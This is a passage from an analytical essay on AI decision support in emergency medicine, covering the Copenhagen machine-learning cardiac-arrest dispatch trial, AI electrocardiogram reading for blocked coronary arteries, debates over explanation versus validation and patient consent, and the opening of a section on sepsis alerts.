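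The trial randomized individual calls, so the same dispatchers worked in both groups. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and then done better on calls without one, which would hide some of the benefit. The protocol, *Randomized clinical trial of machine learning assisted recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, dates from August 2019, almost a year after enrolment began. Late protocols usually raise the suspicion that researchers chose outcomes to suit their results, but this is less of a worry when the main result is negative.

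Across all 169,049 calls, the software again had higher sensitivity than the dispatchers, at 85.0 per cent against 77.5. Its specificity was lower, at 97.4 per cent against 99.6, and so was its positive predictive value, at 17.8 per cent against 55.8. The software's results on these live calls were very close to its results on the 2014 recordings. It did not lose accuracy as the Leeds program had at other hospitals, but it was still working at the centre whose calls it was trained on.

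### If dispatchers had acted on every alert

Blomberg and colleagues also calculated that if dispatchers had always followed the software, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 in the group with alerts and 32 in the group without. They would also have recognised the other 296 arrests in the group with alerts about 20 seconds sooner.

The software gave 4,283 false alerts. In 2,764 of those calls, dispatchers sent the full response for a cardiac arrest anyway, perhaps because many of these patients were dangerously ill with something else. In the other 1,519, they sent a smaller response or none. If they had acted on the alerts, they would have sent full responses to these calls too, raising the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens from 56,449 to 57,968, an increase of 2.7 per cent.

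There would have been about 28 additional full responses for each additional arrest recognised (1,519 divided by 54). In a region of 1.8 million people, that would have meant roughly three more full responses a day and one more recognised arrest every nine days.

### The threshold for acting

Whether 28 responses are too many depends on how much good a recognised arrest does and how much harm an unnecessary response does. Let *p* be the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest, given everything the dispatcher knows, including the alert. Let *B* be the benefit of a full response if there is an arrest, and *C* the cost of sending one if there is not. Acting then has an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. The dispatcher should act when

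*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*). If the benefit is 99 times the cost, the threshold is 1 per cent. If it is only four times the cost, the threshold is 20 per cent.

A dispatcher may therefore have good reason to defer to an alert and send an ambulance while correctly believing that the patient is probably not in arrest. Two dispatchers can agree that an alert is probably false and still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about *B* and *C*.

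The trial counted recognised arrests and CPR instructions. It did not examine survival or delays to other patients, so it did not measure *B* or *C*. A rough calculation with invented figures shows why they matter. Suppose recognising an arrest raises the patient's chance of survival by five percentage points. One additional survivor would then require 20 additional recognised arrests and about 560 additional full responses. If one in every 1,000 of these responses kept an ambulance from someone else who died as a result, obeying every alert would prevent more deaths than it caused. If the rate were one in 300, it would cause nearly two deaths for each one it prevented. Cities could therefore have good reason to treat the same alert differently, depending on how many ambulances they have free.

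The threshold also depends on the action. Asking the caller to describe the patient's breathing takes a few seconds, so it is worthwhile at a much lower probability of cardiac arrest than sending a doctor across the city. This supports the 2019 proposal to use alerts to prompt questions. The dispatcher has to ask what the breathing looks and sounds like, because a caller who hears gasping may answer yes when asked whether the patient is breathing.

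### The record on disagreements

For decisions about deference, *p* in the rule should be the software's positive predictive value on calls where the dispatcher is not convinced, as in the invented example of 1,000 patients. The software's overall positive predictive value is 17.8 per cent, which would make a full response worthwhile if its benefit is more than 4.6 times its harm. But that figure is the average over all alerts, including those on calls where the dispatcher recognises the arrest without help.

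In the trial, 54 of the alerts that dispatchers had not fully acted on concerned real arrests and 1,519 did not, so an estimated 3.4 per cent of such alerts are correct. At that probability, acting on an alert is worthwhile only if the benefit when the arrest is real is more than 28 times the harm when it is not. A service that used the overall figure of 17.8 per cent would set the required benefit about six times too low.

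The 2014 recordings support a figure of this size. The reported specificities imply about 2,900 false alerts from the software and about 1,300 false suspicions from the dispatchers. Some of these must have been on the same calls, but the paper does not report how many. The software alone therefore flagged 117 calls with an arrest and between 1,600 and 2,900 without one, which means that between 4 and 7 per cent of the alerts it alone raised were correct.

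The estimate of 3.4 per cent has several weaknesses:

- The two counts come from different groups of calls. The 54 missed arrests are from the 654 calls analysed, while the 1,519 responses are from all the false alerts. By subtraction, the researchers had excluded another 305 alerts about real arrests. If dispatchers missed some of those too, the true ratio is lower than 28 to one.
- For real arrests, the researchers counted whether the dispatcher recognised the arrest, but for false alerts they counted whether a full response went out. A dispatcher can send a full response without realising that the patient is in arrest, and then the alert would have added only the CPR instructions.
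- The 3.4 per cent describes disagreements that lasted until the end of the call. When an alert first appears, many dispatchers have not yet made up their minds and will recognise the arrest seconds later. The probability at that moment must be higher, but the paper gives no figure for it.
- Dispatchers had seen only about half of these alerts. Someone who has seen an alert and still disagrees may be right more often than someone who never saw it.

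Dispatchers can also use details of the call to judge an alert more accurately than they could from the average for all disagreements. In the 2014 recordings, callers were more often unable to reach the patient in arrests that only the software recognised than in those that dispatchers recognised (8.5 per cent against 1.8 per cent), and dispatchers had more often failed to ask about consciousness (13.2 per cent against 3.8 per cent). An alert deserves more weight in either of these circumstances, and almost none if the dispatcher can hear the patient talking, a clear exception like Meehl's broken leg.

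### Why dispatchers did not follow the alerts

Hildt points out that no empirical study has investigated why the alerts had so little effect, so every explanation is conjecture, though some have more support than others.

False alerts are the most obvious possible explanation, since more than four in five alerts were wrong. The number of alerts is less likely to have been the problem, because the system displayed only about five a day to the whole centre over 16 months, and each dispatcher would have seen few of them. Their experience of those few may have mattered more. Dispatchers who remained unconvinced by an alert were right about 97 per cent of the time, so anyone who learned how the calls turned out would have become more confident in ignoring the next one. That confidence would be reasonable as a judgement about the patients' diagnoses, even if *B* is large enough to make ignoring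 the alerts a mistake. *Cardiac Arrest*, a 2025 review of technology for treating the condition, takes the trial as a reason to make such software more specific.

Blomberg and colleagues blame insufficient training and write that, in hindsight, they should have done more to teach dispatchers about the software. Better training can improve recognition of cardiac arrest. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* cites a study by Hardeland and colleagues in which teaching, simulated calls and feedback raised recognition from 89 to 95 per cent and cut delayed recognition from 21 to 6 per cent. Similarly, doctors in Leeds improved while they received feedback on their own diagnoses. But Hardeland and colleagues studied the recognition of arrests in general, so their study does not show that training would have made the Copenhagen dispatchers follow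 the alerts.

Hildt thinks the lack of explanation could also have played an essential role, because dispatchers had no way to tell whether an alert was right. This is plausible, but the trial cannot confirm it, since no group received alerts with reasons. An explanation would also have to be very short to be useful during a call. The screen could show the words that raised the probability most, such as "snoring", and the dispatcher could then ask about them. Whether clinicians are entitled to rely on a system that gives no reasons is a separate philosophical dispute, which also arises with AI readings of heart tracings.

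Dispatchers may also have learned little from the alerts that they did not already suspect. The average alert came only 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest, often perhaps while the dispatcher was already asking about breathing. The software and the dispatcher also relied on the same caller. *When the machine is wrong* (2023), a later study of the software's mistakes by Blomberg and colleagues, found that it tended to miss arrests when callers described symptoms misleadingly, reported normal breathing or had trouble with the language. Dispatchers are known to make errors for the same reasons. A second adviser adds less when it makes the same mistakes as the first, and the absence of an alert is little reassurance when the caller and the dispatcher do not share a language well.

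### Individual judgement or a standing rule

In the trial, Copenhagen let dispatchers decide how to respond to each alert. It could instead have required a full response to every alert, a policy that Blomberg and colleagues call "extreme obedience".

Individual judgement has value here. Dispatchers recognised 600 of the 654 arrests analysed, and they sent less than a full response to 1,519 of the 4,283 patients with false alerts. A standing rule of sending a full response to every alert would catch the 54 arrests that dispatchers missed and save time on the others, but those 1,519 patients would also get a full response they didn't need. The software's higher sensitivity does not settle whether the rule is better. On these counts, it is better than the dispatchers' judgement if recognising one more arrest is worth more than 28 unnecessary responses.

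The ambulance service can make that comparison better than a dispatcher can. It can find out how often an unnecessary response delays help for someone else, how many patients survive after early CPR, and how often ignored alerts turn out to be real. A dispatcher cannot work this out with a frightened caller on the line, and sees too few missed arrests to learn from them. A dispatcher who followed the rule would be relying on evidence that other people could check, as with a good guideline.

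A rule would still need exceptions, because sending a full response to a patient whom the dispatcher can hear chatting in the background would waste an ambulance. But if dispatchers may make an exception whenever they feel sure, the rule becomes individual judgement again, with the overconfidence that Dawes, Faust and Meehl described. A better rule would list the exceptions in advance. For example, it could require dispatchers to ask again about consciousness and breathing after every alert, and to send a full response unless the patient is awake and able to speak. Dispatchers could then use what they can learn in a few seconds, but could not override an alert because of a general feeling that it is wrong. Some hospitals have turned sepsis alerts into orders in a similar way.

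The service would also need a rule for calls in which the software gives no alert. Dispatchers recognised 10 arrests in the 2014 recordings that the software missed, and during the trial the software was down for a quarter of all calls. Even if dispatchers had to act on every alert, they should therefore still act on arrests they recognise without one. In practice they might stop doing so if they came to rely on the software and asked fewer questions of their own. The estimate of 54 additional arrests depends on dispatchers staying as attentive as before, which the trial did not test because its dispatchers always had to decide for themselves.

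A service could also raise the software's threshold for alerts, which would mean fewer false alarms under a standing rule but more missed arrests. Or it could set two thresholds, a low one that prompts a question and a high one that triggers a full response.

### Dispatch centres in 2025 and 2026

Research since the trial has not settled whether alerts help patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) covers 18 studies, found in a search of work published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, and of those only the Copenhagen trial was about cardiac arrest. The second trial, by Spangler and colleagues, tested software that ranks less urgent patients when ambulances are scarce. Dispatchers put the right patient first in 68.3 per cent of cases with the software and 62.5 per cent without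 it, but Lee and colleagues judged the trial at high risk of bias.

Their review includes two further studies of cardiac arrest software after its introduction. In Sweden, Byrsell and colleagues found a sensitivity of 86 per cent and a median recognition time of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. In the later Copenhagen study, Blomberg and colleagues found a sensitivity of 84.5 per cent and a positive predictive value of 17.1 per cent. Lee and colleagues also rated both studies at high risk of bias. In another 11 studies, researchers developed new models for various dispatch tasks, but none reported independent external validation. Lee and colleagues conclude that AI is still "far from routine implementation" in emergency medical services.

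Some newer work concerns the stage after recognition. Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR*, a 2026 article by one of the tool's developers, describes a language model that coaches bystanders through CPR. The developers compared its instructions with those of human dispatchers on recorded 911 calls, without telling the assessors which was which, and report that it did better in every comparison. The possible benefit is considerable, because even in Copenhagen dispatchers gave CPR instructions in fewer than two-thirds of the arrests analysed. But callers in the recordings were responding to a human, so the study cannot show how they would have followed a machine. Sweden's emergency-call operator, SOS Alarm, has instead automated repetitive steps of the dispatch process to save time and reduce the load on its staff, as Fredman and Byrsell describe in *From manual routines to life-saving automation*.

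Without waiting for more trials, Seattle's fire department has used software from Corti, the company behind the Copenhagen system, on all medical 911 calls since December 2023. Constantin (2026), in *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*, reports that the department neither told the public nor put the software through the review that the city's surveillance law provides for. EMS1 (2026), in *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure*, adds that the deployment has raised questions about privacy and oversight. Such secrecy weakens the argument for standing rules, which depends on people outside the dispatch room being able to check the evidence. Seattle's callers also mostly speak English, and Blomberg and colleagues warned in 2019 that their results needed testing in other languages and organisations.

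## AI reading of the electrocardiogram in suspected heart attack

Many heart attacks begin when a clot blocks a coronary artery, which supplies the heart muscle with blood. The muscle beyond the clot starts to die, but opening the artery quickly can save much of it. To open it, a doctor passes a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart, injects dye to show the blockage on X-ray (angiography), and inflates a small balloon there. The Christ Hospital in Cincinnati links waits of more than 90 minutes to a threefold higher death rate, though patients who wait longer may differ in other ways.

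Most people who come to an emergency department with chest pain have no blocked artery, and the procedure to open one can cause bleeding or a stroke. To decide quickly who needs it at once, hospitals rely heavily on the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. Guidelines recommend that a doctor read the ECG within ten minutes of the patient's arrival, which is much longer than a dispatcher in Copenhagen has. Software can now detect a blockage from tracings in which many doctors would not see one.

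### The ST-elevation criterion

Each heartbeat leaves a tall spike on the ECG as the heart's main chambers contract and a rounded wave as they recover. The ST segment, the stretch between the two, often rises when an artery is blocked. The ECG records 12 views of the heart, called leads. Herman, Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model detecting acute coronary occlusion*, give the standard criterion as a new rise of at least 1 mm in two neighbouring leads. In leads V2 and V3, on the front of the chest, the minimum is 2 mm for men aged 40 or over, 2.5 mm for younger men and 1.5 mm for women.

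Patients whose ECG meets the criterion have an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (heart attack), or STEMI, and go for angiography at once. Patients whose blood tests show a heart attack but whose ECG does not meet the criterion can usually wait until later that day or the next. Guidelines also recommend faster action for patients without ST elevation who have certain high-risk signs, such as pain that persists despite treatment, but hospitals apply this advice inconsistently.

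The ST-elevation criterion can miss a blocked artery or raise a false alarm. Herman and colleagues cite research in which 25 to 30 per cent of patients with a non-ST-elevation heart attack had an acutely blocked artery, which doctors discovered only at a delayed angiogram. These patients were about twice as likely to die as other patients with non-ST-elevation heart attacks. Meanwhile, 15 to 25 per cent of emergency angiograms for suspected STEMI find no artery responsible. Some cardiologists therefore want to classify heart attacks by whether an artery is blocked, and use the term "occlusion myocardial infarction" whatever the ST segment looks like.

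### A network trained on blocked arteries

Herman and colleagues trained a neural network on 18,616 ECGs from 10,543 patients with suspected heart attacks. A neural network is a program containing many numbers that training adjusts until its outputs match known answers. Here the answers came from angiograms and from two doctors with expertise in spotting blockages on an ECG. The network takes 2.5 seconds of recording from each of the 12 leads, which at 500 readings a second comes to 15,000 numbers. Its first part detects patterns within each lead, and the second combines them into a single score. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a blockage.

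Nobody specified which patterns the network should detect. A doctor could inspect all of its roughly 210,000 adjustable numbers without learning what in a particular tracing raised the score, so it is opaque in a way the Leeds program was not.

The test covered 2,263 hospital visits by other patients in Europe and the United States. In 489 of them, the patient had a blocked or badly narrowed artery that needed urgent treatment.

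| Herman and colleagues | Blockages found (of 489) | False alarms (of 1,774) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-elevation criterion | 159 | 41 | 32.5% | 97.7% |
| Two expert readers | 357 | 77 | 73.0% | 95.7% |
| Network, standard threshold | 394 | 111 | 80.6% | 93.7% |
| Network, higher threshold | 322 | 45 | 65.8% | 97.5% |

At the higher threshold, the network found 163 more blockages than the criterion and raised four more false alarms. On these figures, the network is the better choice under almost any weighting of missed cases against false alarms.

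The relevant figure for disagreements is again how often the network is right when it flags a patient who does not meet the criterion. At the standard threshold, the table implies that 235 to 330 such patients had a blockage and 70 to 111 did not, so the network was right in 68 to 83 per cent of these disagreements. The estimate for ignored alerts in Copenhagen was 3.4 per cent. By the threshold rule from that case, immediate angiography would be worthwhile even if its benefit to a patient with a blockage were only half its harm to a patient without one.

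The case for following the network over an expert is weaker. The network found 56 of the 132 blockages that the two expert readers missed, but it also raised between 34 and 111 false alarms that they did not. When it flagged a patient they had cleared, it was right between 34 and 62 per cent of the time. However, few emergency doctors read ECGs as well as these two experts. According to a figure cited by Herman and colleagues, cardiologists recognise 49 per cent of blocked arteries as STEMI.

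Several features of the study limit how far a doctor elsewhere can rely on it. The patient had a blockage in more than a fifth of the visits. That share might be 5 per cent in a department that records an ECG for every patient with chest pain. If the network's error rates stayed the same there, it would be right in only 29 to 47 per cent of the cases where it disagreed with the criterion. The study also counted an artery with some remaining flow as blocked if doctors had opened it urgently, so the correct answer depended partly on what doctors chose to do. When the researchers counted only arteries with little or no flow, the network's positive predictive value fell from 78 to 48.5 per cent.

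The study was also retrospective, and several of its authors worked for Powerful Medical, the Slovak company that developed the software. The network was compared with two experts who had labelled some of its training data, so it had partly learned to reproduce their readings.

### Later evaluations

The same company's network, sold as Queen of Hearts, has since been tested in a larger American study. According to the American College of Cardiology's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* (2025), researchers retrospectively ran the network on the first ECGs of 1,032 patients for whom doctors at three centres had called out the emergency angiography team between 2020 and 2024. The network detected 553 of the 601 confirmed STEMIs, while standard triage had detected 427 on the first ECG, according to the College's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe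 Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025). The reported false positive rate was 7.9 per cent for the network and 41.8 per cent for standard triage.

The comparison of false positives is much weaker evidence for the network than it looks, because the study included only patients for whom doctors had called the team. Each of the 431 patients without a STEMI therefore counted as a false positive for standard triage, and the network could not do worse. The 41.8 per cent is 431 divided by all 1,032 patients. If the 7.9 per cent is also a share of all patients, it represents about 82 false alarms, or 19 per cent of the patients without a STEMI. That would fit *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, a 2026 paper on what appears to be the same registry, which reports that the network correctly excluded 80 per cent of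 patients without a heart attack. The study also left out patients for whom doctors never called the team, in whom a missed blockage would do the most harm.

A hospital in Busan, South Korea, tested a different system during live care. Its doctors saw the software's reading on alternate days throughout 2024. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* reports that the software was more sensitive for STEMI than doctors alone (96.7 per cent against 68.3 per cent) but less specific (75.9 per cent against 84.5 per cent).

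Software can also perform less well in new settings than its developers hope. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis* describes a prospective test of a Korean network on 12,630 European patients with suspected heart attacks. The network scored a patient with a heart attack higher than a patient without one 78 per cent of the time in one group of patients and 84 per cent in the other. The equivalent figure for Herman's network was 94 per cent, but the results are not directly comparable because the Korean network had to detect heart attacks of every kind, including many without a blocked artery.

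Two reports from March 2026 concern patients without ST elevation, the group in which the software and the criterion conflict most. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced a study in which AI readings outperformed standard pathways at finding blocked arteries in such patients. In high-risk patients who had already gone for emergency angiography, Queen of Hearts had a specificity of 78 per cent, well below the 93.7 per cent of 2023. The software maker's summary of that study, *AI enhanced electrocardiogram for detection of occlusive myocardial infarction* (2026), describes the software as best used as a triage aid and notes that reading several ECGs in succession improved detection.

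### Two randomised trials in Taiwan

All of these studies measured accuracy. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, a December 2025 review, found only 11 prospective trials of AI ECG reading for any purpose and warned that accurate diagnosis does not by itself improve outcomes.

One of the 11 is ARISE, which Lin and colleagues published in 2024. More than 43,000 patients at a Taipei hospital had an ECG during the trial. Whether a patient's doctors received AI alerts for STEMI depended on the date, according to MDedge's *AI ECG gets STEMI patients cath lab sooner*. The review *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* reports that, for patients in the emergency department, the median time from arrival to opening the artery was 82 minutes with alerts and 96 without. It also notes that the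 trial had only 145 confirmed cases, 77 with alerts and 68 without, and that the analysis did not keep every patient in their randomly assigned group.

Links Medicus reports 85 cardiac deaths with alerts and 116 without, but no significant difference in deaths from all causes. Faster treatment of STEMI can explain little of the gap in cardiac deaths, because there were 201 such deaths and only 145 confirmed STEMIs. At least 56 of those who died, and probably many more, did not have a confirmed STEMI. ARISE also tested speed of treatment in patients who met the existing criterion. Its results are a reason for a hospital to install the alerts, but they don't show what a doctor should do when the software and the criterion give different results.

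Lin and colleagues also ran a trial of a different alert, which warns doctors that a hospital patient's ECG suggests a high risk of death. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) covers 15,965 patients and 39 doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of patients died in the group with alerts and 4.3 per cent in the group without, or about one fewer death for every 143 patients. The result only just reached statistical significance, with a plausible reduction in risk of 1 to 30 per cent. The benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk ECGs, who received more intensive care when their doctors were warned. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* notes that several of the researchers had a financial interest in the system.

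Lin and colleagues could not fully explain why the alerts saved lives. The warning named no treatment, so the doctors must have decided what to do themselves, and the trial measured the combined effect of the software and the doctors.

### When the guideline allows waiting and the network finds a blockage

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman has had chest pain for an hour. Her ST segments are elevated by 1 mm in V2 and V3, below the 1.5 mm that the criterion requires for women, and she has none of the high-risk signs. The network flags a blockage. The guideline allows her to wait for blood tests and perhaps have an angiogram the next day, but given the network's track record, she may well be losing heart muscle already.

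Evidence-based practice supports both courses, because the guideline and the network's record both count as evidence. But the guideline covers who should have immediate treatment, and the network's record covers only who has a blocked artery. To base immediate treatment on the network's record, the doctor has to assume that opening a blocked artery at once helps patients without ST elevation about as much as patients with it.

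That assumption is reasonable, since heart muscle without blood dies whatever the ECG looks like. Hellerman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model*, also describe higher mortality among patients with a non-ST-elevation heart attack and a totally blocked artery. But this evidence is observational, so a higher death rate among patients treated late does not prove that earlier treatment would have saved them.

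A randomised trial of patients who fall below the criterion could test the assumption. In Turkey, the DIFOCCULT-3 trial compared the two ways of classifying heart attacks in about 6,000 patients. Its registry entry, Başakşehir Çam & Sakura City Hospital's *Time for a Diagnostic Paradigm Shift From STEMI/NSTEMI to OMI/NOMI*, predicts that treating by blockage will limit damage to the heart. Powerful Medical's *PMcardio reports positive RCT results and late breaking clinical science* (2025) claims success in a randomised trial and refers readers to the published design of DIFOCCULT-3. But that approach combines AI with clinical judgement, blood tests and scans, so even a clear success would not show that doctors should follow the network when they disagree with it. Another trial, whose registry entry Syfrah reproduces, tests the assumption more directly. It randomly assigns patients who do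 not meet the criterion to care with or without an AI reading, and measures how soon they are treated and how much heart muscle they lose.

Developers could remove the conflict by building software that never departs from guidelines. Pardoux and Kerasidou (2025), in *Compliance with Clinical Guidelines and AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, consider two ways to do this. One is to train the software only on cases that complied with guidelines, but they know of no database of such cases, and a system trained on one could still give non-compliant advice. The other is to check each output against the guidelines and suppress any that conflict.

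Pardoux and Kerasidou reject suppressing AI advice that departs from a guideline. Guidelines do not cover every patient, particularly those with several illnesses, and they can contradict other medical knowledge. They also go out of date, and software that enforced them would help keep them in place after better evidence had appeared. Pardoux and Kerasidou would have the software show the advice, label it as a departure from the guideline and give the reason for the departure. The clinician and patient could then decide whether to follow the advice.

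If the output of Herman's network had been suppressed whenever the ST segment was too low to meet the criterion, the network could have found at most 159 of the 489 blockages, the same number as the criterion alone. Every blockage that the network detected and the criterion missed would have been discarded.

Pardoux and Kerasidou acknowledge that displaying the conflict can overload clinicians, and much of the reflection they hope for would take longer than ten minutes, which is too long in an emergency. A short label such as "blockage likely, ST criterion not met" would still help by showing the doctor where the disagreement lies. Pardoux and Kerasidou also suggest showing the software's output only after the clinician has made an assessment, to reduce automation bias. With an ECG this would take seconds, and it would give the hospital a record of how often the clinician and the software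 were each right.

The doctor treating the woman in the example has options besides the laboratory and a ward bed. The doctor can repeat the ECG after ten minutes to look for a change, use ultrasound to check whether part of the heart has stopped moving, and ask a cardiologist to look at both readings. The network's record is strong enough to justify doing all of this at once. If the pain continues and the checks do not point clearly away from a blockage, that record is also a good reason for immediate angiography, even though the ST criterion remains unmet.

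### Validation and drugs of unknown mechanism

The doctor would then be acting on an output that nobody can fully explain. Holm sets out two positions on whether this is justified. On the Validation View, it is justified if the system has passed the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, the doctor must also have an explanation of why the system produced the output.

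The philosopher Alex John London defended reliance on accuracy in a 2019 article. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) recounts his point that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. London argued that patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor can explain it. He called it "simply a lethal prejudice" to prefer a less accurate system because it is simpler, without good evidence of some compensating benefit.

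The ST-elevation criterion is about as easy to understand as a diagnostic rule can be, since anyone with a ruler can check it. On Herman's figures, it misses 163 blockages that the network would find with almost the same number of false alarms. If a hospital kept to the criterion only because doctors understand it, some patients would lose heart muscle as a result.

The comparison with drugs also sets a standard that most of these networks have not met. Researchers gave such drugs to some patients and not others, compared the results, and found that the drugs worked. For ECG networks, most of the evidence concerns accuracy on stored tracings. The alert for risk of death comes closest to London's examples, because a randomised trial found fewer deaths although nobody fully understands why. A supporter of the Validation View who applied the drug standard would accept that alert more readily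 than even an accurate network for detecting blockages, because that network's effect on patients has only been inferred.

A drug also tends to act in much the same way in different hospitals, while the Leeds program lost accuracy outside Leeds. Unlike a drug, an ECG network can produce a reading that conflicts with the doctor's. When it flags a tracing that looks harmless to an experienced cardiologist, at least one of them is wrong, and knowing why the network flagged it might show which. London's defenders can reply that colleagues disagree too, and that people often invent reasons for judgements they reached in some other way. But a colleague can at least answer a follow-up question, such as whether an old scar on the heart would explain the tracing.

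Hatherley and colleagues accept that the drug examples refute the case for a complete ban on opaque systems. But they argue that a more accurate system does not always do more good, because patients benefit only if clinicians respond to it well. A slightly less accurate system that clinicians understand and use may save more lives than an opaque one they ignore. The Copenhagen trial fits this concern, since more sensitive software made no clear difference to what dispatchers did. In the Taiwanese trial of the alert for risk of death, however, doctors gave high-risk patients more intensive care. Whether clinicians will act on an opaque alert seems to depend on the alert and the setting, and a hospital can measure whether they do.

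The trade-off between accuracy and understanding may also be less stark than London supposed. Herman and colleagues mention an earlier system that also beat the standard criteria, using 73 ECG features that its developers had selected by hand. If such a system came close to the network's accuracy, a hospital would have good reason to prefer it, because doctors could discuss the features it uses.

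### Explanations on the tracing

Queen of Hearts offers a limited form of explanation. Powerful Medical describes a display that highlights the parts of the ECG that most influenced the result, and presents it as a way to help clinicians understand and trust the software.

A highlight shows where the network found something but not what it found. If the display marks the rounded wave after the ST segment in lead V3, the important feature might be the wave's height, its width, or its size compared with the spike before it. Holm describes the same problem with highlighted lung images and notes that clinicians tend to assume the highlight refers to whatever they already find significant. A doctor who suspects a blockage may therefore take the highlight as confirmation, while one who doubts it may still see a normal wave. Holm thinks written explanations could reduce this ambiguity. He answers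 critics who dismiss such simplified accounts as false by pointing out that scientists learn from simplified models such as the ideal gas law.

Hatherley and colleagues are more sceptical. An explanation that a second program adds afterwards only approximates what the network did, so the doctor can doubt the explanation as well as the network's reading. They also distinguish an explanation of how a system reached a judgement from a justification of that judgement. A doctor who disagrees with the system needs the justification, and a highlight on the relevant wave gives them little reason to change their mind.

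Validation can provide some of the help that people hope to get from explanations. Herman's network had a sensitivity of only 57.9 per cent on ECGs with a broadened main spike, which occurs when the heart's electrical signal spreads abnormally slowly. A doctor can spot a broadened spike in a second or two and give the network's all-clear much less weight. For this, the validation test must include enough such ECGs and doctors must know the result, but they do not need to know how the network reads them.

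Doctors will find it harder to check a positive result when they cannot see the signs of a blockage on the ECG themselves. *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization*, a 2026 paper on a network trained on 540,372 emergency ECGs, acknowledges that people have limited ability to oversee software that detects blockages in this way. It concludes that randomised trials with outcomes that matter to patients are needed, and does not propose better explanations as a substitute.

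### Consent with minutes to spare

Holm bases his main argument for explanations on shared decision-making. He borrows an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a patient with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor can describe the side effects and report that the system is very accurate, but cannot tell the patient why this operation is predicted to do better than the alternatives. Holm thinks the patient therefore lacks information central to the choice. He applies the argument only to decisions that clinician and patient ought to share, and accepts that in other cases validation alone may sometimes justify deferring to the system.

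Some heart attack patients arrive unconscious, for instance after a cardiac arrest. The doctor then has nobody to deliberate with, so this argument gives no reason to insist on an explanation. The patient's known wishes still count, but they have nothing to do with how the network read the tracing.

Holm also argues that clinicians are responsible for the evidence they use and must be able to understand and justify it. This argument holds whether or not the patient is awake, but it is unclear how much understanding it requires. A doctor understands the evidence well enough to defend a decision based on it if they know that researchers checked the network against angiograms, how often it was right when the ST criterion was not met, and which tracings it reads badly. Doctors already rely on many laboratory tests without knowing the chemistry. Requiring more understanding than this would need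 a justification other than the patient's right to choose.

A conscious patient with a few minutes to consent is a harder case. Part of Holm's argument is weaker here because the network gives a diagnosis rather than ranking treatments, as the system in the breast cancer example did. A ranking can contain value judgements that the patient would reject. Holm quotes a passage on consent that makes a similar distinction, which says that patients need to know "the confidence of a given diagnosis or the rationale of a treatment prediction". A validation study can measure confidence in a diagnosis.

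The doctor could tell the 58-year-old woman that the usual sign of a blocked artery is missing, but that software with a good record has flagged one. The doctor could also explain roughly how often the software is right in such cases, and what could go wrong if she has the procedure or waits. This takes a minute or two. The doctor should mention the disagreement even though it may worry her, because she may reasonably want to know that the recommendation goes beyond the standard criterion.

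Even in an emergency, there is often time to talk with the patient. In ARISE, half of the STEMI patients in the emergency department waited at least 82 minutes from arrival until a doctor opened the artery, even with alerts, and much of the conversation can happen while the team prepares. The patient's condition may limit the discussion more than time does. Someone who is frightened, in severe pain and perhaps on morphine can agree to a procedure but may not be able to weigh percentages. More detail about the network's reasoning would not make that patient's consent better informed.

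Hospitals also decide part of this before any patient arrives, when they choose whether software will read patients' ECGs at all. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that the ethics board waived informed consent in ARISE, so patients did not choose whether their doctors would receive alerts. The researchers did obtain consent for the trial of the alert for risk of death.

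Some patients will ask why the software disagrees with the standard test, and the doctor will have to admit that nobody can say in detail. Patients are entitled to refuse the procedure for that reason. But some evidence suggests that many people would accept less explanation in return for greater accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which citizen juries were less inclined to put explanations ahead of accuracy in health care than in other fields. The jurors were not making the choice as patients in an emergency, so the study can only suggest what people with a suspected heart attack would choose.

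## Sepsis alerts in hospital wards and emergency departments

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure may fall, the kidneys may fail and the patient may become confused. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and often give fluid into a vein to raise blood pressure. Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

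Clinicians usually have hours rather than minutes to treat sepsis. However, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 per cent increase in mortality. If that is a relative increase, a delay of six hours would raise a 15 per cent risk of death to about 19 per cent.

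No single test confirms sepsis. Fever, a fast heartbeat and low blood pressure all have other causes, so clinicians can miss sepsis early. Researchers also disagree about which patients had it, which affects every published figure on the accuracy of sepsis alerts.

### From vital signs to a score

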